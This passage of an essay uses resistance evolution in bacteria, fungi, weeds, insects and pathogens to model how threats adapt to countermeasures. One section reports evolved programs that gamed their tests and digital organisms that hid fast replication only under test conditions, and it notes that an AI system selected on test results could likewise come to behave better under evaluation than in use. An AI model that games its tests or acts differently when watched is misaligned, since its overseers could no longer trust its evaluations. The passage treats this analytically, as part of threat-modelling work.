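In the clearest series, Luria and Delbrück grew 87 separate cultures and exposed them to the virus only at the end. They found no resistant bacteria in 29 cultures, a single one in each of 17, and more than 200 in each of four. The mean was 28.6 and the variance about 6,400, over 200 times what the first explanation predicts. As a check, they also took repeated samples from a single culture, whose bacteria all had the same history. In one set of these samples, the mean was 16.7 and the variance 15, about what chance alone would produce.

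The share of cultures with no survivors also gives an estimate of the mutation rate. If the average culture has m mutations, the chance that a culture has none is e⁻ᵐ. A third of the cultures had none, so m was about 1.1. Dividing that by the 240 million bacteria in each culture gives about five mutations per billion bacteria. A second method, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, gave about 25 per billion. Luria and Delbrück attributed the difference to more early mutations than their theory predicted. Both estimates are well below the 100 per billion in the worked example, but at either rate almost any population of a billion would still contain resistant mutants.

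Luria and Delbrück claimed proof only for the case they had studied. They were also lucky in their choice of bacteria, as Greenspan and Kukan (2024) explain in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*. About half of bacteria are thought to have CRISPR, a defence that stores fragments of a virus's DNA after an attack, but the strain they used had no working version of it. A working version would have made the results harder to interpret. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) argues that the classic experiment does not rule out Lamarckian evolution, in which organisms pass on changes they acquired in response to their surroundings.

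### The dispute over directed mutation

A virus that kills within minutes gives bacteria little opportunity to respond. Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller pointed out in *The origin of mutants* (1988) that the fluctuation test could therefore show that some mutations arise regardless of their usefulness, but not that all do. The three researchers looked for exceptions in *E. coli* with a defective gene for digesting lactose. With only lactose to eat, these bacteria couldn't grow, but they stayed alive and had time to change.

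About 20 colonies able to use lactose appeared within two days, and about eight more appeared each day after that. When Cairns and colleagues added the lactose one or three days late, the colonies were delayed by the same amount. Mutations for an unrelated trait, resistance to the amino acid valine, did not accumulate in the meantime. The bacteria seemed to produce the mutation for using lactose only when lactose was present.

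Another strain could use lactose only after at least two mutations, each rarer than one in 100 million. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of less than one in ten million that a billion bacteria would include one with both mutations. Yet colonies of this strain produced bacteria that could use lactose in about two weeks. Cairns and colleagues suggested that cells may have mechanisms "for choosing which mutations will occur".

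If they had been right, ordinary mutation in bacteria would have been highly directed, but later experiments pointed to random mutation. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (Frenoy and Bonhoeffer, 2018) describes two competing explanations for the lactose results. One is that starvation triggers a stress response that raises the mutation rate across the whole genome. The other is that some bacteria happen to have extra copies of the defective gene. The gene still works very slightly, so these bacteria can grow slowly on lactose, and each extra copy is another place where a mutation could repair the gene.

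The second explanation is especially relevant to judging agency. In it, lactose makes a repair more likely in the gene that needs it, although nothing in the cell has identified the problem, so an observer who saw only the result could easily think the repair was deliberate. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* supports part of this explanation in another species. Three methods, including a fluctuation test, indicated that the first duplications arise during ordinary growth, before the bacteria are starved.

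According to *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Cairns's later work with Foster helped show that lactose was not directly causing the useful mutations. Some biologists still see a form of control in these results. *What is mutation?* attributes Cairns's mutants to stress responses that increase mutation, and suggests that such regulation may be the norm. These responses give a starving cell more mutations when it needs them, even if each mutation is no more likely to be useful.

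The extent to which stress speeds up adaptation is also uncertain. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer found that standard methods overestimate mutation rates under antibiotics because they ignore dying cells. If four cells die for every five divisions, the population grows by only one cell, but its DNA has had five chances to mutate. Correcting for this reduced the apparent increase in mutation rate under a low dose of norfloxacin from 14-fold to sixfold, and eliminated the increase under kanamycin. Both drugs also reduced the amount of new genetic variation (N × μ), because the fall in the number of bacteria (N) outweighed any rise in the mutation rate (μ).

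CRISPR is a stronger case of directed change, but how directed it is varies by species. Koonin and Wolf (2016), in *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, compare two bacteria. In *E. coli*, the stored fragments come from foreign DNA 100 to 1,000 times more often than from the bacterium's own. In *Streptococcus thermophilus*, the choice of fragments appears to be random. Most cells store a piece of their own DNA and die when the defence attacks it, and the few that happen to store viral DNA survive.

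The accuracy in *E. coli* comes partly from a side effect of DNA copying. The system collects fragments from places where copying has stalled and the strands have broken, and fast-copying foreign DNA has many more of these places for its length. Koonin and Wolf conclude that mutation ranges continuously from random to directed, and that evolution can produce the whole range without any purpose.

### A metre of antibiotic

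Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, made the steps towards resistance visible. They let *E. coli* spread across a plate 120 cm long and 60 cm wide. The ends had no drug, and each band of drug towards the middle was ten times as concentrated as the one before. The strongest band had 3,000 times the dose of trimethoprim that stops ordinary *E. coli*, or 20,000 times the dose of ciprofloxacin.

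The bacteria spread until they reached a band where they couldn't grow. Eventually a mutant that could grow there appeared at the boundary, and its descendants spread across to the next band. The bacteria reached and covered the strongest band in 10 days with trimethoprim and 12 with ciprofloxacin. Bacteria sampled from that band could withstand about 10,000 times as much trimethoprim, or 100,000 times as much ciprofloxacin, as their ancestors.

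In a second set of plates, Baym and colleagues put the drug-free area next to a band with a very high drug concentration. The bacteria never crossed it, because no available mutation gave enough protection to do so in one step. They did cross when there was a band of moderate concentration in between, where partly resistant bacteria could multiply until a further mutation appeared among them. They had more difficulty when the concentration in that middle band was too high.

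Baym and colleagues liken this to evolutionary rescue, but without a time limit. In a patient whose dose is rising, a mutant has to appear before the population dies out, whereas bacteria on the plate could remain at the boundary for as long as the experiment lasted. A defender who strengthens a countermeasure in small steps, or applies it unevenly, may similarly allow a threat to adapt one step at a time.

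The leading bacteria weren't always the most resistant. Many of the mutations that gave resistance to ciprofloxacin also reduced growth. Further mutations behind the front restored growth and often increased resistance as well, but the surrounding bacteria had already used up the food, so these mutants stayed where they were. When Baym and colleagues moved some of them ahead of the front, as a planning opponent would have tried to do with its best variants, the mutants grew where the leaders couldn't.

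More mutations did not speed up adaptation either. Lineages with a faulty DNA-proofreading gene arose at least six times in the trimethoprim experiments. Bacteria from these lineages had more than 60 mutations each, compared with fewer than 12 in the others, but both kinds of lineage reached the strongest band at about the same time.

Baym and colleagues acknowledge that the plate isn't a model of a patient. It has no immune system, and its size affects the outcome, since a wider front holds more bacteria and so produces more mutants. But the main result also holds for another drug. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, *E. coli* crossed five bands of ampicillin within nine days. Their resistance rose more than 400-fold, to levels similar to those found in resistant bacteria from patients.

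### Why some bacteria adapt more easily

Two bacterial populations with the same size and overall mutation rate can still differ in how readily they become resistant. *Resistance potentiators* (MacLean, Mulkern and Shaw, 2026) attributes many of these differences to genes and other genetic features that specifically make resistance more likely to evolve. The paper distinguishes these potentiators from faulty repair genes, which raise the mutation rate everywhere and so also speed up adaptation to viruses or a new food.

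One of their examples of a potentiator is NorA, an efflux pump in *Staphylococcus aureus*. High activity of this pump makes certain mutations in the targets of ciprofloxacin more protective, so selection favours those mutations more strongly. It does not by itself make the bacteria more resistant to the drug. Other potentiators increase the supply of useful variants. For instance, repeated stretches of DNA make it easier for a cell to duplicate a gene that gives weak protection, and many copies can give enough protection.

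*Function-specific epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories towards antibiotic resistance* provides experimental support from 258 strains of bacteria, each missing a different gene. Removing parts of the main efflux pumps drastically slowed the evolution of resistance to all three antibiotics tested, while removing a DNA-repair gene often sped it up. *Polymorphisms in a bacterial signalling pathway alter evolutionary routes of antibiotic resistance* finds that natural variants of a signalling pathway can also change which route *E. coli* takes to resistance.

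Potentiators are harder to identify in bacteria from patients. MacLean and colleagues warn that a gene may be common in resistant strains only because those strains have met more antibiotics, or because it repairs the damage that resistance causes. They also consider some of their own examples debatable, including mutation under stress, which helps bacteria adapt to any stress that triggers it. The laboratory evidence is more direct. In experiments, drugs that block potentiators can slow the evolution of resistance when combined with antibiotics.

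A potentiator, such as the pump or the repeated DNA, may be present in a strain by chance or because it was useful for something else, even though it can make the strain look prepared for a drug it has never been exposed to. A threat model therefore needs more than a population's size and mutation rate to predict how it will respond, even when no part of the population can plan.

### Programs that evolved to pass tests

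Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like cheating. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed computer programs or simulated creatures by mutation and selection. Several involve GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by making random changes and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another project, one version deleted the files that held the correct answers. With those files missing, the scoring program gave every version perfect marks.

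The same collection describes a test that Charles Ofria meant to weed out digital organisms that had mutated to replicate faster. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to climb. Ofria eventually found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Mutants that happened to stop replicating on those inputs passed, however fast they replicated elsewhere.

The concealment needed only a detectable difference between the test and normal conditions, variation in how the organisms responded to it, and repeated deletion of those that failed. An AI system could come to behave better under test than in use in the same way, if its developers repeatedly selected versions by their test results. The difference in behaviour is still dangerous, but it is weak evidence of intent without knowing something about how it arose. The anecdotes also can't show how often this happens,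 because researchers contributed them for being surprising.

Ofria's first repair, randomising the inputs, helped but didn't stop the rise, because some organisms then performed the tasks that sped up replication, but only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster.

Repeating the test would have removed most of those organisms, while favouring ones that performed the tasks less often. An organism that performs the tasks half the time passes ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts. One that performs them a tenth of the time passes all ten about 35% of the time, but it gains less speed.

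Ofria eventually solved the problem by measuring replication rates in the normal environment. He tracked these rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Halting in a separate test environment no longer protected an organism from deletion.

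## How long drugs, pesticides and insect-killing crops stay effective

Doctors and farmers have much patchier information than Ofria, who could measure every organism in his population at any time. They often learn about resistance only when a patient fails to recover or a field stays diseased. But their records cover more than a century of countermeasures against hazards that can't plan, so we can use them to estimate how quickly blind selection makes a defence ineffective outside the laboratory.

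### From first use to first resistance

*Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development* (Stennett, Back and Race, 2022) covers the 38 classes of antibiotics in clinical use. It gives the dates, found by searching the medical literature, when doctors first treated an infection with each class and when someone first reported resistant bacteria from a patient. *Fungicide Resistance in Crop Pathogens* (Brent and Hollomon, 2007) gives approximate dates for 14 classes of fungicide, the chemicals that protect crops from fungi. The table shows some of the shortest and longest times before resistance appeared. It also includes two weedkillers and Bt crops, which carry genes for insect-killing proteins from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*.

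| Countermeasure | First use | Resistance | Years between | What the second date records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythromycin and related antibiotics | 1952 | 1952 | 0 | Resistant bacteria from a patient |
| Penicillins | 1941 | 1945 | 4 | Resistant bacteria from a patient |
| Vancomycin and related antibiotics | 1958 | 1987 | 29 | Resistant bacteria from a patient |
| Phenazine antibiotics | 1962 | 2014 | 52 | Resistant bacteria from a patient |
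| Tyrothricin (antibiotic) | 1941 | None by 2022 | More than 80 | – |
| Strobilurin fungicides | About 1996 | 1998 | 2 | Loss of disease control |
| Organo-mercury fungicides | About 1924 | 1964 | 40 | Loss of disease control |
| Chlorsulfuron (weedkiller) | 1982 | 1987 | 5 | Resistant weeds in a field |
| Glyphosate (weedkiller) | 1974 | 1996 | 22 | Resistant weeds in a field |
| Bt crops | 1996 | Three cases by 2005 | 9 or fewer | Loss of pest control |

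Resistance appeared in patients within four years of first use for half of the 38 antibiotic classes, and within ten years for 28 of the 38. Perron and colleagues' rule that resistance to every licensed antibiotic appears within a few years therefore holds for most classes. But five classes went more than 20 years without a report of resistance, and two of those, including tyrothricin, still had none in 2022.

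Tyrothricin is a mixture of closely related peptides, or short chains of amino acids, that together damage a bacterium's DNA, make its cell membrane leak and displace the proteins in that membrane. A bacterium would have to survive all of this at once, which is the same obstacle that makes two drugs harder to resist than one. Researchers haven't been able to produce significant resistance to tyrothricin even in the laboratory. Stennett and colleagues think it has also helped prevent resistance that doctors use the drug only on the body's surface.

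Vancomycin lasted 29 years for a different reason. It attaches to a part of the cell wall that no gene encodes directly, so a mutation can't easily change the target. Disease-causing bacteria instead became resistant by acquiring genes from the microbes that make this kind of antibiotic and have to protect themselves from it.

Resistance to a drug can go unreported for years because doctors rarely use the drug or because resistance is hard to prove. Twenty years passed before anyone reported resistance to the sulphones, but doctors used them mainly for leprosy, a neglected disease, and the drugs were so weak that resistance was difficult to prove. The enniatins, the other class with no reported resistance, are toxic to human cells, so doctors have used them very little.

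The oldest fungicides have lasted best. *Worldwide emergence of resistance to antifungal drugs challenges human health* (Fisher, Hawkins and colleagues, 2018) reports that farmers first used copper and sulphur on crop diseases more than 150 years ago, and Brent and Hollomon report that both remain fully effective. Most of the fungicides that failed quickly were newer products that travel inside the plant. Brent and Hollomon list a single target in the fungus, large pathogen populations, rapid reproduction and repeated spraying as signs of high resistance risk.

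How fast resistance evolves is partly predictable. *Fungicide resistance risk assessment based on traits* (Grimmer, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2014) covers 61 European cases of resistance to single-target fungicides. Resistance was first detected between two and 24 years after a product's introduction. A model based on traits of the fungus, the fungicide and the farming system explained 61% of that variation. A threat model therefore can't give a hazard one adaptation speed, because the speed also depends on the countermeasure and how people use it.

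Comparing hazards by generations instead of years can reverse their order. At the laboratory rate of one division every half hour, the four years that penicillin lasted would contain about 70,000 bacterial generations, though bacteria in patients may well divide more slowly. *Delaying quantitative resistance to pesticides and antibiotics*, a 2022 modelling study, gives a comparable figure of a few tens to a few hundreds of generations for resistance in the field. An insect with four generations a year would need 25 years to complete 100, so it could develop resistance more slowly than the bacteria in years but much faster in generations.

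A pest's generation time doesn't necessarily help predict when it will become resistant. *Insect–plant relationships predict the speed of insecticide adaptation* (Crossley, Snyder and Hardy, 2020) analysed more than 17,000 pest–insecticide pairs. In its main model, pests with more generations a year didn't become resistant significantly sooner, and in an alternative model they tended to become resistant later.

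### When resistance appears and when control fails

The dates in the table record different events. Brent and Hollomon use "field resistance" for the presence of resistant variants in the field, even if they are rare or only weakly resistant, and "practical resistance" for an observable loss of disease control. Field resistance doesn't always lead to practical resistance. Brent and Hollomon describe scientists and commercial competitors who found a few resistant fungi and concluded that a product was failing, although it still controlled the disease well.

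The opposite mistake, blaming resistance whenever a spray works poorly, is also common. Growers may instead have applied the spray badly, used a product that had deteriorated or misidentified the disease. Allatt faced the same difficulty with the Newcastle locks, some of which had just broken. For fungicides, a laboratory can settle the matter by testing whether fungi from the field survive a dose that used to kill them.

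A countermeasure can remain partly effective even after resistance to it is confirmed. Fisher and colleagues report that fungi resistant to benzimidazole fungicides cause complete control failures, while resistance to azole fungicides is generally partial. A threat model that records only whether resistance exists would not distinguish these two cases.

Resistance can also appear before a countermeasure is on sale. Researchers found resistance to the strobilurins in field trials before their commercial launch and in wider field populations within two years after it. A sample of *Shigella flexneri*, a cause of dysentery, collected in 1915 is resistant to both penicillin and erythromycin, decades before either drug was in use. Researchers also used family trees built from bacterial DNA to estimate that methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) emerged in the mid-1940s, about 14 years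 before doctors began using methicillin.

*Genomic resistance in historical clinical isolates increased in frequency and mobility* (Kaul, Souque and colleagues, 2025) recounts both cases and looks for more in a British collection with samples dating back to 1885. The researchers matched 1,817 bacterial genomes to the year each sample was collected. Among 698 samples from common disease-causing species, they found genes and mutations associated with resistance to drugs not yet in medical use. These were generally rare, but for most classes of antibiotic they became significantly more common after the drugs were introduced. They also appeared increasingly in pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

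The collection isn't a random sample of the world's bacteria, and a resistance gene has no effect if the cell doesn't use it. Some of the later rise probably reflects researchers' growing interest in resistant strains, as Kaul and colleagues acknowledge. But the general pattern fits Luria and Delbrück's finding that variants arise before the countermeasure and become common because of it. When resistance to a drug appears in its first year, as with erythromycin, the date may reflect only how soon someone looked for it.

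### Whether newer drugs fail sooner

In several widely cited timelines, resistance seems to arrive faster than it used to, which could mean that evolving hazards are getting better at adapting. Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020), in *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, plotted data for 18 antibiotics and found that resistance tended to appear sooner after a drug's introduction if the drug was newer. The year of introduction accounted for 29% of the variation in time to resistance (R² = 0.29) for these antibiotics and 60% for 15 antifungals.

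Witzany and colleagues then tried to trace each date to its original source. They couldn't verify many of the sources for the antibiotics, and concluded that the available data did not support the trend, though it might still be real. For the antifungals, the trend weakened but remained statistically significant (R² = 0.40) when they kept only the 14 with traceable sources.

They propose three explanations, which could all be partly true:

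- **More use.** People use more antimicrobials than they once did. To explain the trend, though, the newer drugs would have to be the more heavily used ones, and doctors keep some of them in reserve. Witzany and colleagues consider this the least likely explanation.
- **Better surveillance.** Resistance to older drugs may have appeared early and gone unnoticed for years.
- **Earlier adaptation.** Many new drugs are variations on old ones, and resistance genes have accumulated in the environment, so a new drug may meet bacteria or fungi that are already partly resistant.

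Witzany and colleagues point out that it would be reassuring if surveillance were the only explanation, because adaptation would not have sped up. Some evidence from insects supports the surveillance explanation. Crossley and colleagues found that resistance was reported earlier in species with more scientific publications about them. This could be because researchers look harder at those species, but the most damaging pests also attract the most research and may get the most spraying, which could make resistance evolve sooner.

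Stennett and colleagues' dates, each with a source, allow a rough check on whether resistance to antibiotics is appearing faster. The median wait for resistance was four years for the 19 classes first used before 1960 and six years for the 19 later ones, the reverse of the supposed trend. But the median was only three years for the nine classes introduced since 1970, compared with five for all the earlier ones. The result depends on the cutoff year, so these data are weak evidence for acceleration.

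How long a drug appears to last also depends on the starting date. Witzany and colleagues report that daptomycin lasted two years. Stennett and colleagues give its class six years, from 1999 to 2005, because they count from the first trial in patients. American regulators didn't approve the drug until 2003.

Leaving out the drugs that still work can make resistance appear to be arising faster even when it isn't. A list of failures compiled in 2007 could include a drug from 1950 that had lasted 50 years, but it could include a drug from 2000 only if that drug had failed within seven. The newest drugs on such a list will therefore always be ones that failed quickly.

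### Half-lives and survivors

The same omission makes countermeasures look less durable than they are. A countermeasure half-life is the time by which half of a set of comparable countermeasures have failed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a health agency has introduced ten drugs. Six failed after 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 12 years, or 40 years of use in total. The other four still work after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, which adds another 50. The agency has therefore seen six failures in 90 countermeasure-years, or one for every 15 years of use. If the risk of failure is the same every year, the half-life is

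ln 2 × 90/6 = 10.4 years

An analyst who looked only at the failed drugs would drop the survivors' 50 years and get ln 2 × 40/6, or 4.6 years. Both calculations use the same six failures, but leaving out the survivors makes the drugs seem less than half as durable.

Statisticians call the four survivors right-censored, because the agency knows how long they have lasted so far but not when they will fail. Crossley and colleagues kept such cases in their analysis. Their larger dataset had 748 pairings in which the insect had become resistant and 16,654 in which nobody had yet reported resistance, so a list of failures would have left out more than 95% of the pairings. Not all of the pairings without reported resistance are successes, since farmers may seldom have used a given insecticide on a given pest. On the other hand, the dataset leaves out the least adaptable pests, because it includes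 only species that had become resistant to at least one insecticide.

The correction is also large for fungicides. Brent and Hollomon's 14 classes lasted 135 years in total before control failed, giving a half-life of 6.7 years. Adding only four of the classes that had not failed, with 150 years each for copper and sulphur and 40 each for two groups of mid-twentieth-century fungicides, raises the half-life to more than 25 years. Anyone who judges AI safeguards from published accounts of broken ones will likewise underestimate how long safeguards last, unless they also count those that attackers tried and failed to break.

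The formula assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a countermeasure that has worked for 20 years is as likely to fail next year as a new one. This is often wrong. In the simulations in *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* (Madgwick, Tunstall and Kanitz, 2024), resistance rarely appeared at first, then peaked briefly, then continued to appear in a long tail of late cases. A few years without resistance would therefore be poor evidence that a new pesticide will last, but one that still works after the peak may have a good chance of lasting much longer.

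The antibiotic record also has a long tail. Half of the 38 classes had met resistance after four years. If the risk had stayed constant, half of the remaining classes would have met resistance every four years after that, leaving about one class without resistance after 20 years. Five remained, perhaps partly because some drugs are harder to resist than others. The easy ones would then fail first, and the remaining drugs would increasingly be the hard ones. If so, an average half-life is a poor guide to either kind, and tyrothricin's record is little reassurance about a new drug with one target.

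### Bt crops and refuges

Bt crops show how people can deliberately slow the evolution of resistance. Farmers first planted them in 1996 and had planted more than a billion hectares in total by 2019. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) uses "practical resistance" for these crops in much the same sense as Brent and Hollomon do for fungicides. Cases of practical resistance rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020, in 11 pest species and seven countries. The planted area also grew, which gave insects more opportunities to evolve resistance, so the rise doesn't show that each crop now fails sooner.

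The 2020 count remains the standard one, and a December 2025 review, *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*, still cites it. A 2026 framework for monitoring insect-killing crops, *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops*, separates early warnings of resistance from documented failures in the field.

The main way to delay resistance is a refuge, an area of ordinary plants where insects without resistance can survive. A refuge feeds some of the pests, but it delays resistance because of how insects inherit the trait. Each insect has two copies of the relevant gene, one from each parent. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is resistant and the trait is recessive, so an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on the Bt crop. About one insect in 500 then carries a single resistant copy, and only one in a million carries two.

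If every field grew the Bt crop, the few survivors could mate only with one another, and all their offspring would be resistant. With a refuge of non-Bt plants nearby, a survivor will almost certainly mate with one of the many susceptible insects that grew up there. Their offspring inherit just one copy of the resistance gene and die if they feed on the Bt crop.

Refuges fail when a single copy of a resistance gene is enough for an insect to survive. In one review that Carrière and Tabashnik cite, resistance was recessive in six of nine cases where resistant insects had stayed below 1% of the population, but in none of five cases of practical resistance. Refuges also work less well when resistant insects are already common, or when there are too few ordinary plants to supply enough susceptible mates.

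Two other traits seem to matter. The first is that resistant insects often grow or reproduce less well on ordinary plants, so a refuge selects against them. Carrière and Tabashnik estimated that this disadvantage averaged 14% for pests with practical resistance and 30% for those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and depended on leaving out one species. The evidence was clearer for the second trait, how well resistant insects survive on the Bt crop. Pests with practical resistance survived there 76% as well as on ordinary plants, compared with 43% for the others.

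A large natural experiment in northern China suggests that refuges can work even when resistance is neither rare nor recessive. Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, monitored a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton and many other crops. A single copy of one mutation makes the moth resistant. This mutation rose from 0.1% of gene copies in 2006 to 10% in 2016, and Guan and colleagues expected it to spread quickly after that, but it was still at 10% in 2020. The share of caterpillars that survived a test dose of the toxin did not increase significantly between 2016 (7.6%) and 2020 (9.3%).

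During that period, farmers planted less cotton, most of which was Bt, and more corn and other non-Bt crops that the moth also eats. Non-Bt plants rose from an average of 66% of the moth's food plants in 2007–2015 to 85% in 2016–2019, weighted by how many moths each kind of plant produces. Farmers switched because cotton needed more labour, its price had fallen and government policy favoured corn, not because they were trying to manage resistance.

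Guan and colleagues simulated the spread of the mutation to see whether the refuges could explain the halt. The mutation would have passed 75% by 2007 without any refuges, and by 2009 if only ordinary cotton had acted as a refuge. With all the ordinary food plants included, the model predicted 13% in 2020, close to the 10% they observed. They also considered whether changes in insecticide spraying could explain the halt, but spraying against the moth had increased on other crops and decreased on cotton, the opposite of what that explanation requires.

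The halt covers only four years, and no region kept growing cotton for comparison, so other causes remain possible. The mutation also kept becoming more common among the resistant insects, even as its overall frequency stayed level. Guan and colleagues warn that a new mutation that harms the insects less, or widespread planting of Bt corn, could restart the rise in resistance. In the United States, Bt varieties made up more than 75% of both corn and cotton between 2009 and 2020, and many populations of a closely related moth now have practical resistance. Brazilian farmers planted Bt corn, cotton and soy, and the fall armyworm quickly became resistant to the toxins in all three.

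Australian farmers grew cotton with a single Bt toxin for eight years, keeping at least 70% of the cotton ordinary as a refuge, and resistance remained rare. They switched to cotton with two toxins in 2004 and three in 2016. A second toxin slows resistance for the same reason a second drug does.

Refuges exploit a weakness of evolving hazards that opponents who plan don't share. A resistant moth that mates with a susceptible one passes on only half of its genes, so interbreeding dilutes the resistance. A burglar who has learned to pick a lock keeps that skill when he meets others who haven't, and may teach them, so leaving some houses unlocked would not dilute the skill.

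### Weeds that resemble rice

Selection can also make weeds harder for people to recognise. Asian farmers have weeded rice fields by hand for centuries. One of the most common weeds is barnyard grass, which usually sprawls outwards and often has a reddish base. In hand-weeded fields, some populations instead grow upright with green bases, as young rice does. Plants that looked slightly more like rice were more likely to escape the weeders and set seed, so the resemblance improved over many generations. Genetic comparisons of barnyard grass from the Yangtze basin suggest that this mimicry arose about a thousand years ago. Biologists call it Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

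Barnyard grass resembles rice only in the traits weeders check, and only while they are checking. It is easy to tell from rice once it flowers, but by then most of the weeding is over. Ofria's organisms similarly behaved well only under test conditions. A more skilful weeder removes more weeds, but also selects for a closer resemblance, because the weeds that survive are the ones that look most like rice. The grass survived weeding even though only the farmers could look, reason and plan.

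## Escape from antibodies and vaccines

Vaccines are the main exception to this record of countermeasures failing against hazards that can't plan. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) point out that resistance to a new drug usually appears within years, whereas most human vaccines still protect people decades after their introduction. Vaccination was largely responsible for eradicating smallpox, and no strain ever emerged that could pass between vaccinated people.

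Influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to antiviral drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval, and several species of bacteria that readily become resistant to drugs have never escaped a vaccine. The difference between drugs and vaccines therefore doesn't seem to come from bacteria, which people associate with drugs, being more adaptable than viruses, which they associate with vaccines. Kennedy and Read looked instead at how the two kinds of countermeasure work.

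### Acting early and on many targets

An infection usually starts with a few viruses or bacteria, which multiply for hours or days before the person feels ill. Doctors normally prescribe a drug only after that, when the population may be enormous and already contain many mutants. A vaccine prepares the immune system to attack at the start, which keeps the population smaller, so it produces fewer resistant mutants. In monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. In rodents, tuberculosis vaccination cut the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

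Early action also makes it harder for a mutant to spread. A patient who starts treatment late may already be infectious, so a variant that dies more slowly under the drug has more time to infect other people. In a vaccinated person, the same small advantage often doesn't help the variant spread, because it never becomes numerous enough to be passed on.

The other cause is that vaccines often have more targets than drugs. A drug often blocks one step in one chemical process, while a vaccine often presents the immune system with several of the pathogen's proteins. Antibodies, the immune proteins that recognise a pathogen, attach to each of these at several sites. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person can have about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin alone. To survive, a pathogen would have to change many sites at once, as with drugs given in combination. People also make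 different antibodies in response to the same vaccine, so a variant that gets past one person's defences may fail in the next person it reaches.

In Kennedy and Read's mathematical model, early action and many targets together delay resistance much more than either does alone. A likely reason is that many targets are a serious obstacle only if partial changes are useless, and early action makes them useless. If a variant that evades a few antibodies can spread slightly better, the pathogen can collect the changes one at a time, as Baym's *E. coli* did when they crossed the plate band by band.

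Some evidence supports each cause separately. HIV routinely becomes resistant to the drug zidovudine when infected patients take it alone, but taking it soon after exposure to the virus reduced health workers' risk of infection fivefold. The two cases differed only in when the drug was taken. As for targets, measles virus and poliovirus commonly escape from a single type of antibody in the laboratory, but the vaccines against both have remained effective for decades.

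The vaccines in use may not be a fair sample, however. HIV, hepatitis C and malaria vaccines have been very hard to develop, partly because the proteins that antibodies recognise on these pathogens vary so much. If candidate vaccines against changeable pathogens fail in trials, the vaccines that reach the public will be those against the least adaptable pathogens. Kennedy and Read acknowledge this possibility, but suggest that their two features could also explain such a pattern. That seems only partly right, because in one experiment they cite, measles proteins tolerated fewer changes than influenza proteins, which is a difference between the viruses, not the vaccines.

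### Vaccines that pathogens have escaped

If Kennedy and Read are right, the vaccines that pathogens have escaped should lack at least one of the two features. The table shows four of the best-documented cases.

| Vaccine | Introduced | Early sign of escape | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek's disease (chickens) | 1970 | Outbreaks in vaccinated flocks within ten years | Early action, because vaccinated birds still caught and spread the virus |
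| Hepatitis B | Early 1980s | Infections in a large vaccine trial, reported in 1990 | Many targets |
| Pneumococcus (seven types) | 2000 in the United States | Escape strains from 2003 | Independent targets |
| Whooping cough (acellular) | 1997 in Australia | Strains lacking one target in the 2008–2012 outbreak | Some of both |

Marek's disease is a viral infection that causes tumours and paralysis in chickens. The vaccines prevent illness but not infection. In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) infected groups of ten chickens with very lethal strains and housed each group with ten healthy, unvaccinated birds. With the two deadliest strains, unvaccinated chickens died within ten days, before they had shed much virus, and none of their companions caught it. Vaccinated chickens infected with the same strains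 lived for 30 days or more, and all of their companions became infected and died. The vaccine kept the birds alive long enough to spread strains that would otherwise have died out with them.

Genetic comparisons suggest that these strains differ from milder ones in how they multiply and interact with the bird's cells. They don't seem to evade particular antibodies. The virus got past the vaccine by becoming more harmful, which hurts unvaccinated birds most.

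Read and colleagues showed that vaccination can keep lethal strains in circulation, but they did not show that it produced them. More severe disease was already appearing in the 1950s, before the vaccine, and farmers have since changed much else, including how long chickens live and how closely related they are. Bull and Antia also point out in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* (2022) that the underlying theory relies heavily on one assumed trade-off between transmission, death and recovery.

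Vaccination against Marek's disease is still well worthwhile. *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern* (Kennedy and Read, 2018) reviewed six suspected cases of vaccine resistance and found that losses linked to the disease at slaughter in the United States had steadily declined despite the resistant strains. The current standard vaccine has protected flocks for three decades, though *High-fidelity long-read sequencing of an avian herpesvirus reveals extensive intrapopulation diversity* (2025) notes recent reports of strains that can overcome it.

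The hepatitis B vaccine looks much easier to escape. Almost all of its protection depends on antibodies to one site made of nine amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a single mutation there can be enough to evade them. Variants with such mutations appeared soon after the vaccine was introduced. Most turn up in babies of infected mothers or in liver-transplant patients, who have the virus before the vaccine has produced immunity, so in these cases the vaccine also acts too late to stop the infection early.

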